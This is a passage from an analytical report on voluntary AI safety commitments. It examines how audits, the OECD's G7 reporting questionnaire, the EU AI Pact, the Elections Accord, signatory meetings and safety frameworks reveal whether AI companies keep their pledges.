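Outside auditors can compare a company's report with the records behind it and find, for example, that 300 people have access rather than the reported 85. They can also run their own tests. But they see only what their contract covers, and they can miss a problem that nobody wrote down.

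Employees can reveal what a company hides from its auditors, such as a failed break-in test that managers left out of the files, which makes them the best source on deliberate deception. They can't replace the other checks, because nobody can plan when an employee will come forward, and an honest employee on one team may not know what another team is doing. Whistleblower protection means that the company may not sue or dismiss employees for speaking to a regulator, or enforce a secrecy agreement against them.

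Developers have often resisted audits, arguing that outsiders would see their secrets, and evaluators have worried that developers who see the test questions could train their models to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that dealt with both concerns. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on safety prompts that nobody had used before. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights then went into an enclave, a sealed part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

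The pilot is good evidence that an outside body can examine a company's private model without either side revealing its secrets. But AVERI sent its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score, so customers learned that a test had happened but not how the model performed.

### The G7 code's questionnaire

The G7 governments committed in March 2024 to monitoring their code of conduct. The OECD wrote a questionnaire for this with advice from companies, academics and civil society groups, and opened it in February 2025. Developers and deployers of advanced AI in eligible countries may fill it in, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

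The first version of the OECD's questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on identifying risks, managing them, publishing information about models, internal governance, labelling AI-made content, research, and benefits to society. Some of the questions are demanding, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats and which test results it makes public. But the OECD hardly ever asks for a figure. For example, a company has to say how it shares information about incidents, but not how many it had. Eight of the 39 questions concern research and benefits to society, such as projects that support the United Nations' development goals, which give companies plenty of room to advertise.

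Filling in the form takes about three to four hours, or five to six minutes a question, according to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*. This short time helps to attract companies and is enough to describe a policy, but collecting new evidence on whether the policy works would take much longer.

Thirteen companies promised to take part in the first round, which closed on 15 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them had reports online by 23 April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October. By the end of the year the OECD had published 25 reports, from organisations as different as Microsoft and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta and xAI had not filed. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised on the questionnaire had answered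 it.

#### What the first reports contained

The OECD's analysis of 20 reports mainly describes common practice. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses put the information in contracts. Several participants said that filling in the form had helped their technical, legal and executive teams work together. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of these findings, says the reports are sometimes difficult to compare.

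Bogen and colleagues are more critical. They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. In their table of submissions, Microsoft's report is 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10.

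Most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and many did not distinguish measures already in place from those they were only planning. The study found that companies under heavy public scrutiny, which could easily have given more detail, sometimes gave less and pointed readers to documents they had already published. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. These connections are less worrying because the study did not praise the companies' reports.

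Some answers were specific. OpenAI reported in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had examined its model GPT-4o before release. It also said that in 2024 it had signed up to the Safety by Design principles of Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. Under these principles, developers should consider children's safety at every stage of building a model. OpenAI said it runs Thorn's detection software on every image that users upload or generate, and compares every upload with a list of known abuse images.

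That is a better answer than a promise to protect children, because an auditor could test the claim about "every image". But OpenAI did not say how many images the software caught, estimate how many it missed, or say how many new images its own models had produced despite the safeguards. A reader learns how widely OpenAI uses the software, but not how well it works.

#### Late reports and an unused penalty

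The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to complete its reporting form at least once every 12 months, answer every question and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered everything and that its links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true.

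The OECD may delist an organisation, removing it from the public page of participants, if the organisation turns out to be ineligible, goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for more information, or has given inaccurate answers or acted against them. Delisting could be a real penalty for a false report, but the OECD does not check the substance of reports, so somebody else would have to discover the falsehood and tell the OECD.

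The yearly rule is also less strict in practice than its wording suggests. When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, it only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually (OECD, 2026). Microsoft and OpenAI reported in April 2025 and next reported for the third quarter of 2026, well over 12 months later. The switch to the new questionnaire may explain the delay.

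By 30 November 2026, the OECD's list contained 35 reports from that year. Sixteen came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 19 came from new participants. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first year, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had not reported again more than 12 months after their first reports. TELUS Digital was also one of the nine, but its absence may mean little because its parent company did report again.

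The OECD does not mark overdue reports on its list. It gave 31 of the 35 reports from 2026 the same publication date, 2 October, although some were for the second quarter. A reader therefore can't tell which companies filed promptly and which waited until September.

At the launch in May, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had promised to report using the new form. Six months later, about 20 of them were on the list of organisations that had reported, though a few others may have filed under different names. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had promised to report but were not on the list. Meta and xAI had not promised to report and had not done so. Anthropic filed a report without having promised one.

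Version 2.0 is shorter and more structured, and it gives model developers, application developers and deployers questions that fit their roles. This should make it easier to compare companies in the same role. It may also shift the scheme's focus away from the companies whose models pose the greatest risks, since OECD (2026) says the new form is particularly meant for small and medium-sized firms. Ten of the 19 newcomers were French, in the year France held the G7 presidency, and they include a freelance marketplace and the Paris transport operator. Their reports may be useful to their customers, but most have no frontier models to report on.

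### What the AI Pact's percentages can show

The European Commission asks companies that sign the AI Pact's three pledges, on governance, high-risk systems and staff training, to report 12 months after joining. The Commission had received 105 reports by December 2025, according to its *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). More than 230 organisations had pledged by then, and the rest were to report at the end of their own first year.

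According to the Commission, all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three promises, and more than half had gone beyond them, for example by improving human oversight. These figures are hard to interpret. If 105 organisations had reported, the reports covered fewer than half of the signatories, so the Commission must either have had another source for the rest or have meant only those that reported.

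The same uncertainty affects the claim about going further. More than half of the 230 organisations would be at least 116, which is more than the number of reports. If the Commission meant more than half of those that reported, the minimum is 53, or about 23% of the 230. The true share could be far higher, because the others had yet to report.

A company can also report that it has "initiated" a process after doing very little. The word covers both a bank that has mapped every AI system it uses and a start-up that has put the subject on the agenda for its next meeting. Without a baseline, readers can't tell how much of the training and mapping began before companies signed, or would have happened anyway because the AI Act was about to require some of it. The Commission's summary gives totals without naming companies, so outsiders can't identify the weakest performer or ask it to explain its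 results.

Pledgers also used the reports to tell the Commission which parts of the AI Act they found confusing or expensive, and the Commission drew on this feedback when it proposed to simplify the law. This is a legitimate use of the reports, but companies that are also arguing for lighter rules have some reason to emphasise their difficulties. Percentages of this kind are best read as a measure of interest in the pact. To measure compliance, the Commission would need to publish how many pledgers were due to report and how many of those had finished each task.

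### The Elections Accord after the elections

The AI Elections Accord of 2024 required no regular reports. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes three chances the signatories had to report what they had done. In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, asked the signatories in a letter what they had done. In September the accord's website published updates from companies that chose to send one. In December, after the American election, the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 signatories.

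About 85% of the companies gave Warner at least some information, while fewer than half sent an update for the website and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Companies may put more effort into answering a senator, who can write laws about them. Timing could also explain part of the difference, since Warner wrote before the election, when the subject was in the news. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded to all three requests.

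The Brennan Center checked each company's response against the accord's eight commitments and gave each commitment one of three ratings: met, partly met, or not reported or advanced. On average, companies addressed only about two-thirds of the eight. The Center excused companies from commitments that did not apply to them, such as content rules for the chip designer Arm.

The answers varied in quality as well as number. Google told Warner about a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, which the fund could confirm or deny. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform, but described no particular measure. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation, but did not say what it had contributed.

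The Center's scores are generous because it accepted every claim as true and gave each company its best rating from the three opportunities. They are also harsh, because a company that did the work but never wrote about it gets the same rating as one that did nothing. The scores therefore measure how well companies accounted for their promises and are a poor guide to whether voters saw fewer fakes.

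The outcome of the elections doesn't settle that question either. The Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. This could mean that the companies kept their promises, that the threat was smaller than people had feared, or that the effects were hard to detect. Telling these explanations apart would have required figures from the start, such as how many deceptive videos each platform found and how long it took to label them. The accord set no common measures and gave outside groups no way to audit the companies' claims.

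### Can readers catch what a company leaves out?

Critics of self-reports say that companies describe their policies but leave out their results. The G7 reports, the AI Pact's totals and most of the answers on elections support this criticism. A company can truthfully report that it has a red team, a committee and a written procedure even if its model fails the tests.

Defenders reply that even incomplete reports are useful, because once many companies have answered the same questions in public, other people can see what is missing. The Brennan Center's work supports this. It could calculate how much the companies had left out because every signatory of the accord had accepted the same eight commitments. Anyone can see from the OECD's list in a few minutes that Meta has never filed and that Amazon has not filed again.

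Missing reports are much easier to notice than missing facts, because an omission is visible only where a question called for an answer. The OECD's first form had no question that called for the number of security incidents, so a company that had ten could leave the number out and still submit a complete report. Links cause a similar problem, because the linked page can change while the published answer stays the same. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy text from elsewhere.

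The reply also holds only if somebody reads the reports. Even reports that are easy to compare don't make outsiders more likely to notice a breach if nobody reads them. About half of the people who answered the Brookings survey had heard of the G7 scheme but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, mailing lists and similar channels, so the wider public probably knows even less.

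Comparing companies' reports can also make companies less candid. Participants in the G7 scheme strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The objection is partly self-serving, and Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. But the concern has some basis, because if a newspaper ranks developers by the number of incidents they admit to, the developer that looks hardest for incidents could come last. Rankings would do less harm if they scored companies on how completely they answered and counted an admitted failure as a full answer.

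Scoring reports for completeness would not detect false answers, so some answers would need checking. Bogen and colleagues want each report to show which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for audits, overseen by a board of independent experts, so that no company picks and pays its own auditor. These requirements would put off some of the small firms the OECD has worked hard to attract. But version 2.0 already has separate questions for model developers, so the OECD could ask the few companies that build the most capable models for audited figures on incidents, test results and access to weights, without adding questions for other companies.

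## What happens when the signatories meet?

A reader who finds a vague answer in a company's report can do little except write to the company and hope for a reply. In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would keep the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and only some of the others said explicitly that they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The companies had no upcoming meeting at which they would have had to answer.

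At a scheduled meeting of the signatories, usually with the convener, other people can ask follow-up questions and each company can hear its rivals' answers.

### What a meeting adds to a report

Meetings let rivals compare what they do in more detail than a reporting form allows. Two developers may both report truthfully that an outside firm tries to break into their systems once a year. Their engineers could quickly discover in conversation that one developer gives its testers a month and access to the real storage system, while the other gives them three days and a mock-up. The company with the easier test then finds it harder to tell its board that it follows normal practice.

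Companies can also use a meeting to settle what a vague promise requires. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Signatories could disagree in good faith about whether a firm is independent if it also sells the company consulting, or if the company can cancel the contract when it dislikes the findings. Until they agree, nobody can say which of them has broken the promise.

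Lawyers can also interpret commitments without a meeting. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), developers of the most capable models promise to allocate responsibility for risk clearly and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* gave a legal interpretation of these promises. It covers four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also turns the code's measure on allocating them into a detailed checklist. A meeting could then establish which items the companies had read differently and when each company expects to complete them.

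Signatories can use meetings to set dates for carrying out their commitments, since without a date no one can say that a company is late. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission accepted that signatories to the new EU code might need time to carry out all of it, especially the cybersecurity measures, and promised to treat them as acting in good faith. That was reasonable, but it set no deadline. The chair of a meeting can ask each company for the month and year when it will finish. If one company asks for three years when its rivals need only one, it will have to explain why.

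Silence is also easier to notice in a meeting. Many companies ignore reporters' emails, but if five companies in a meeting name their auditors and the sixth does not, everyone notices. This pressure probably works only in small groups. The EU AI Pact has more than 230 members, and twenty of them could miss a workshop without anyone noticing.

Meetings put much less pressure on companies that never signed. Meta signed the White House Accord but not the EU code, while Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code but not the accord. So each company avoids questions in one of the two groups.

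### How a company can get through a meeting unnoticed

Suppose a signatory has not hired the auditor it promised. If it doesn't know the agenda, it can send a policy adviser who truthfully says she will have to check with her colleagues. If the agenda is published in advance and includes the item "name of each company's auditor", the company loses that excuse, and journalists know what to ask.

The company might instead fill its ten minutes with an impressive talk about red-teaming. That is harder to do if the other signatories received its written report a week earlier and saw that the company had left the auditor's name blank.

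The choice of chair affects whether anyone asks about a blank in a company's report. If the companies take turns, this quarter's chair will face questions from the others next quarter and so has a reason to go easy on them. An official or an independent expert has less to fear from the companies, although an official whose government launched the pledge may want it to look successful.

If nobody publishes minutes, a company that is late on a promise is embarrassed only in front of the people in the room. They may include officials who buy its products, but its other customers, its investors and most of its employees will not hear of it. The minutes need to show which promises each company has completed and which are late, but not who said what.

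Finally, the company can promise to hire an auditor soon. That promise puts no pressure on it unless the next meeting begins with a list of the promises made at the last one. Follow-up is easy to neglect because the attendees and the subjects in the news change between meetings.

### The EU's taskforce

The best-documented meetings of AI signatories are those of the Signatory Taskforce for the EU code. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, chairs the taskforce. Joining is optional, and most signatories have joined. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes the taskforce's rules, which the AI Office published with a list of members in a document called the Vademecum. The AI Office must convene the taskforce at least once a year and can call more meetings on its own initiative or when members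 ask. Members discuss how to apply the code and may comment on draft guidance. The AI Office also promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. The taskforce's design follows that of an older one for the EU's code on disinformation.

In 2026 the taskforce met on 30 January, 13 March, 27 March and 17 July. The gaps of six, two and sixteen weeks were too irregular for an outsider to predict the next meeting. There appears to be no public record of a fifth meeting by early December. One possible explanation is that the AI Office set up the taskforce to prepare companies for August 2026, when the office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on their models. But companies can still break their promises after August, and enforcement is likely to raise new questions about what the code requires.

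The July meeting dealt with three subjects, according to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* by the digital-policy project CADE. The AI Office explained how information about the way people use a model after its release could reveal risks that earlier tests had missed. It also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks. These clauses cover cases where a company might change its approach to safety because a competitor has released a capable but possibly unsafe model. The AI Office stressed that companies should rely on them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

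A meeting is a good place to discuss this, since whether a company can justify using the clause depends on what its competitors have done, and many of them are members. A second account, CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), instead describes the clauses as covering cases in which a company considers "advancing model capabilities" in response to a competitor. Relaxing a safeguard and building a more powerful model are different decisions, and the two accounts don't make clear which of them the AI Office was warning against. Neither account explains what would count as exceptional.

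The third subject was copyright, where the public can do some of the checking. Measure 1.3 of the code requires signatories to publish information about the crawlers that collect web pages for training and about how those crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what crawlers may not collect. Signatories must also let rights holders receive automatic notice when that information changes. A newspaper, for example, could sign up for the notices and check whether they arrive.

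CADE names no companies in either account of the July meeting, so readers don't learn who attended, who had a marginal-risk clause or whose crawler information was incomplete. Comparing the Vademecum's list of members with the list of signatories shows who stayed out of the taskforce, but not how members keep their promises.

Even departures from the code can go unexplained. In April 2026 the signatory list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* web page had 28 names besides xAI, which signed only one chapter. By September it had 21. Eight organisations had gone, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight was a well-known model developer, and the page gave no reason for the change. They may have withdrawn, as signatories can at any time, or the Commission may have decided that they did not belong on the list.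 Meeting minutes could have recorded the reason.

The taskforce therefore has a strong outside chair, but it meets on an unpredictable schedule and makes very little public about individual companies. It can still put pressure on companies in private, because the AI Office checks whether signatories follow the code and has legal powers over their models. Customers and investors learn almost nothing from the taskforce that would help them choose between developers.

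### The White House Accord and its five deadlines

The White House Accord has four layers of control, from a company's own monitoring up to its board committee. Each layer covers only one company, so Google would not learn from them how Meta was doing.

The companies could learn this at the regular meetings they agree to hold under a further clause. They would meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The clause commits the companies to writing standards together but not to checking whether they follow them. It also sets no interval between meetings, names no chair and does not require minutes.

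AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that, on the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. The administration's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. The task force had 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. A report on these general risks would not show whether any particular signatory had hired an auditor.

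On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, members of the task force met the six signatories. A White House statement listed all six as attending, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns. The companies left with five deadlines. The table draws on the parts of the statement quoted by CNA (2026) and by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

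| Deadline | What each company is to do | Strength of the wording | Would the public notice a missed deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "Agreed" | Only if someone reveals it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "Agreed" | Only if someone reveals it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "Agreed" | Yes, the next day |
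| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls | "Committed" | Only if someone reveals it |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance | "Will aim to" | Only if someone reveals it |

The meeting was useful because it added five deadlines, all within two months, to an accord that had none. A company that does nothing will have missed a deadline by 1 January, whereas under the original text it could have said for years that it was working on its commitments.

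Only the roadmap has to be public. The commitment to hold a board meeting has the weakest wording, although the directors are the only people in the scheme who would review whether the company was keeping its word. Because the company only "will aim to" hold the meeting, the board could meet in March without anyone having broken a promise.

The White House also used the meeting to reassure the public. CNA reported that officials and companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Neither CNA nor Sputnik mentioned a date for the next meeting.

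### A year of quarterly meetings

None of the main AI pledges seems to require quarterly meetings. The EU taskforce must meet once a year, and the Accord's signatories must meet "regularly". The signatories of the Seoul commitments have met only at AI summits. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten AI companies and six governments had backed by November 2026, includes promises to allow some independent testing and to give early warning of dangers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* mentions no schedule of meetings and describes it as unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

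A quarterly cycle would be easy to add to the Accord. Suppose the six companies and an outside chair meet on the second Tuesday of February, May, August and November 2027. Each company sends the others a short report a week before each meeting, and two weeks after it the chair publishes a table showing which deadlines each company has met. In the example below, the first two deadlines are real and everything else is invented, including the signatory, Larkfield.

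| Date | Event | What comes to light about Larkfield | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | First deadline | It announces its roadmap but has no auditor | Its managers |
| 31 January 2027 | Second deadline | Its board committee meets with no auditor to hear from | Its directors |
| 2 February | Reports circulate | The space for the auditor's name is blank | The chair and five rivals |
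| 9 February | First meeting | It is still arguing with an audit firm about access, and accepts a new deadline of 31 March | The chair and five rivals |
| 23 February | Chair publishes the table | "Auditor: late, now due 31 March" | Everyone |
| 4 May | Reports circulate | It has an auditor, whose contract covers only cybersecurity | The chair and five rivals |
| 11 May | Second meeting | The group decides that audits must also cover biological and chemical risks, and Larkfield accepts a deadline of 31 July | The chair and five rivals; everyone from 25 May |
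| 10 August | Third meeting | It has widened the contract | The chair and five rivals; everyone from 24 August |
| 9 November | Fourth meeting | The auditor has reported to the board, and the chair reviews the year's deadlines | The chair and five rivals; everyone from 23 November |

Rivals and the chair learn of the missing auditor 33 days after the deadline, and the public learns of it after 54. Without the cycle of reports and meetings, Larkfield's roadmap would have been its only public document, and readers might have thought the company was keeping its commitments. The February meeting also helps Larkfield, because if its dispute with the audit firm is about who may handle its model weights, the other companies have probably had the same dispute and can explain how they resolved it.

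Larkfield hasn't lied, because the deadline was for hiring an auditor and it has hired one. But at the May meeting, the group finds out that the promise was too loose and tightens it for everyone, including companies whose own contracts may have had the same gap.

Frequent meetings also reduce what a company can gain by delaying. Suppose Larkfield saves $2m a month by putting off the auditor and expects to lose $10m in business once others find out. If the signatories met once a year, Larkfield could let its promise slip just after one meeting and save $24m before the next, so it would gain by delaying. If they met quarterly, it could save only $6m and would lose money overall. It would break even if they met every five months.

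The calculation works only for promises that a company breaks slowly. A developer that releases a model without the promised tests gets most of its benefit on the day of release, and a meeting ten weeks later can't undo that. For such cases, the group would need a way to call an extra meeting, just as members of the EU taskforce can request one.

The cycle would also need a chair who stays in the post. If the task force's 120 days began on 15 October, they end on 12 February 2027, three days after the first meeting in the example. It is unclear whether the task force will continue after that. A chair who knows that her office may close in the week of the meeting has little reason to ask what will happen by 31 March.

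### Do closed meetings protect the slowest company?

A company can cite a private meeting as proof that it takes a pledge seriously without disclosing its failures. Critics of the US government's dealings with AI companies have good reason to worry about this. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would regulate the most advanced models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration kept its framework private and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed full access to the framework while it worked on its own laws.

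The best reply is that a chair can keep the discussion private and still publish the results in a table like the one in the Larkfield example. Engineers will not describe a break-in honestly if a journalist is listening, and some of what they say would help the next thief. Neither concern applies to publishing whether a company has hired an auditor.

That reply assumes the convener wants to publish bad news. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the Accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. An administration that presents self-policing as a substitute for law would be embarrassed to publish a list of companies that had failed to do it. If the convener won't publish, signatories that have kept their deadlines could publish their own entries, and once four or five had done so, people would ask why the others hadn't.

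### Could rivals agree on a low standard?

Six companies that have to agree on "minimum internal standards" may settle on whatever the least careful of them already does, since that is the only standard all six can meet without effort. AP noted that the companies already followed or had previously promised some of the Accord's measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that it was crucial to ensure that the leading developers' intentions were "well-aligned with the broader interest of the American public". Companies could also lower one another's standards without any agreement. If one developer announces at a meeting that it may use its marginal-risk clause, the others have a reason to use theirs.

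The EU has some protection against this. Independent experts wrote the code, so the companies in the taskforce can discuss it but cannot rewrite it at a meeting. They may comment on guidance, but the AI Office still runs its formal public consultations. Under the Accord, by contrast, the companies themselves meet to set the standards. Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the Accord, which makes the worry more serious.

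The Accord's signatories could reduce the risk by inviting people who gain nothing from a low standard, such as government testers or academic specialists, and letting them record a dissent in the minutes. Each company could also publish its own standard beside the common minimum. Developers that exceed the minimum could then show this to their customers, and an unusually low minimum would be obvious. Critics can quote even a weak written standard and explain what is wrong with it, which is much harder to do with six standards that nobody outside the companies has seen.

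Meetings might equally raise standards. For example, an engineer might hear a rival describe a month-long break-in test and ask their own company to run one. The Accord is too new, and the EU's summaries too short on detail, to show which effect is stronger.

### What competition law rules out

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from meeting privately and agreeing to compete less. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU's treaties contain a similar ban. Having officials in the room does not by itself make such an agreement lawful. Companies that meet to discuss safety should therefore avoid discussing prices, customers and the release dates of future products.

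The hardest case for competition law is a joint decision to slow development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in developing advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to Sputnik. If six companies agreed at a meeting to hold back their next models for three months, the public might be safer, but buyers would have fewer products to choose from. A competition authority would want to know which effect the companies intended. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters after the signing that developers were "moving together as one", Duball reported. He meant safety and innovation, but the phrase could also suggest coordination between competitors.

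Most of the pressure doesn't require that kind of decision. Companies can tell their rivals whether they have an auditor, whether their directors have met and how many faults they have yet to fix. These are facts about their own promises, and sharing them doesn't require any commercial agreement. The roadmaps need more care, because a timeline for safety controls could reveal when a model is due. Companies could send their full reports to the chair, who would pass on only what competitors may see. In the United States, they could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the arrangement.

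A company with something to hide may still claim that its lawyers have forbidden it to answer. The chair can ask for the legal reason in writing and record in the minutes that the question remains open. By the next meeting, the other five companies will have answered the question, presumably with legal advice of their own, so the claim will be less credible.

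## How far have AI companies kept their pledges?

Conveners rarely check whether companies have kept their pledges, so academics and campaign groups have done much of the checking, mostly by reading what the companies publish. Some have scored the same companies several times, which allows a rough test of whether scrutiny improves a company's record.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in October 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the White House text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions, on cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

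A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked. The researchers collected blog posts, model cards, safety frameworks and similar material up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Since about half of the answers were yes, random guessing would have produced agreement about half of the time. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge's vague wording, and the whole team discussed the disputed scores to settle them.

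OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. On average, the companies could document only a little over half of what they had promised. The average score is 53.3% in the published paper's results section, 54% in its abstract, and 52% or 53% in the abstracts of other versions.

They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none scored on all three questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft managed two each, and only Anthropic had described a programme for insider threats. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. If eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two out of three, the average could not exceed 20.8%.)

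A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its model weights unprotected. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to withhold security details that could help thieves. But five companies safely disclosed something about their security, so the other eleven probably could have too.

Watermarking had the highest average score, 92.2%, but many companies got full marks because they don't make audio or images. The eight that do averaged 83.9%. Companies that mostly don't build models got no such allowance on weight security, though that promise made just as little sense for them. The overall average therefore depends partly on how the researchers scored promises that didn't apply.

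Individual points also vary as evidence that a company kept its pledges. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with Thorn and another child-safety group, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Salesforce advertised a bounty scheme for people who find security flaws, but got no point because it didn't say whether the scheme covered its AI systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company scored for helping citizens understand AI.

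Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed that September scored 44.6%. Extra time explains little of this gap, since even the later group had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Inflection signed in July but scored only 36.7%. The other six July signatories, which averaged 74.4%, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to the pledge. Large developers also have more models to document and more staff to do it.

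Companies may have earned some points for things they would have done anyway. The automated search covered everything since the start of 2023, so a programme that began six months before the pledge could still count as keeping it. All sixteen companies earned points for reporting what their models can do, which they also do to market the models.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because each signatory promised one document, a safety framework, by the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows that ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one around that time. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was a draft. Magic, a start-up that signed later, had also published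 one.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their safety frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, though they had had nearly nine months to do so. This suggests that the deadline prompted them to publish, since nothing else about the promise changed at that time.

The other six original signatories missed it. METR found no framework from Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

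Progress almost stopped after the deadline. In December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks among what were by then twenty signatories, and only Nvidia's was new. Nvidia's lateness was more excusable than most, because the British government did not add the later signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), until three days before the summit. xAI's framework was no longer a draft. Eight signatories still had no framework that METR counted: the six that had missed the deadline and two Chinese developers that joined later, 01.AI and Minimax.

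In July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published a framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral has signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office a document that the public can't see. That might satisfy the EU, but it would not fulfil the promise Mistral made in Seoul to publish its framework.

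#### What the frameworks contain

METR also recorded which of the twelve frameworks contain the thresholds and halting conditions that the Seoul signatories had promised.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
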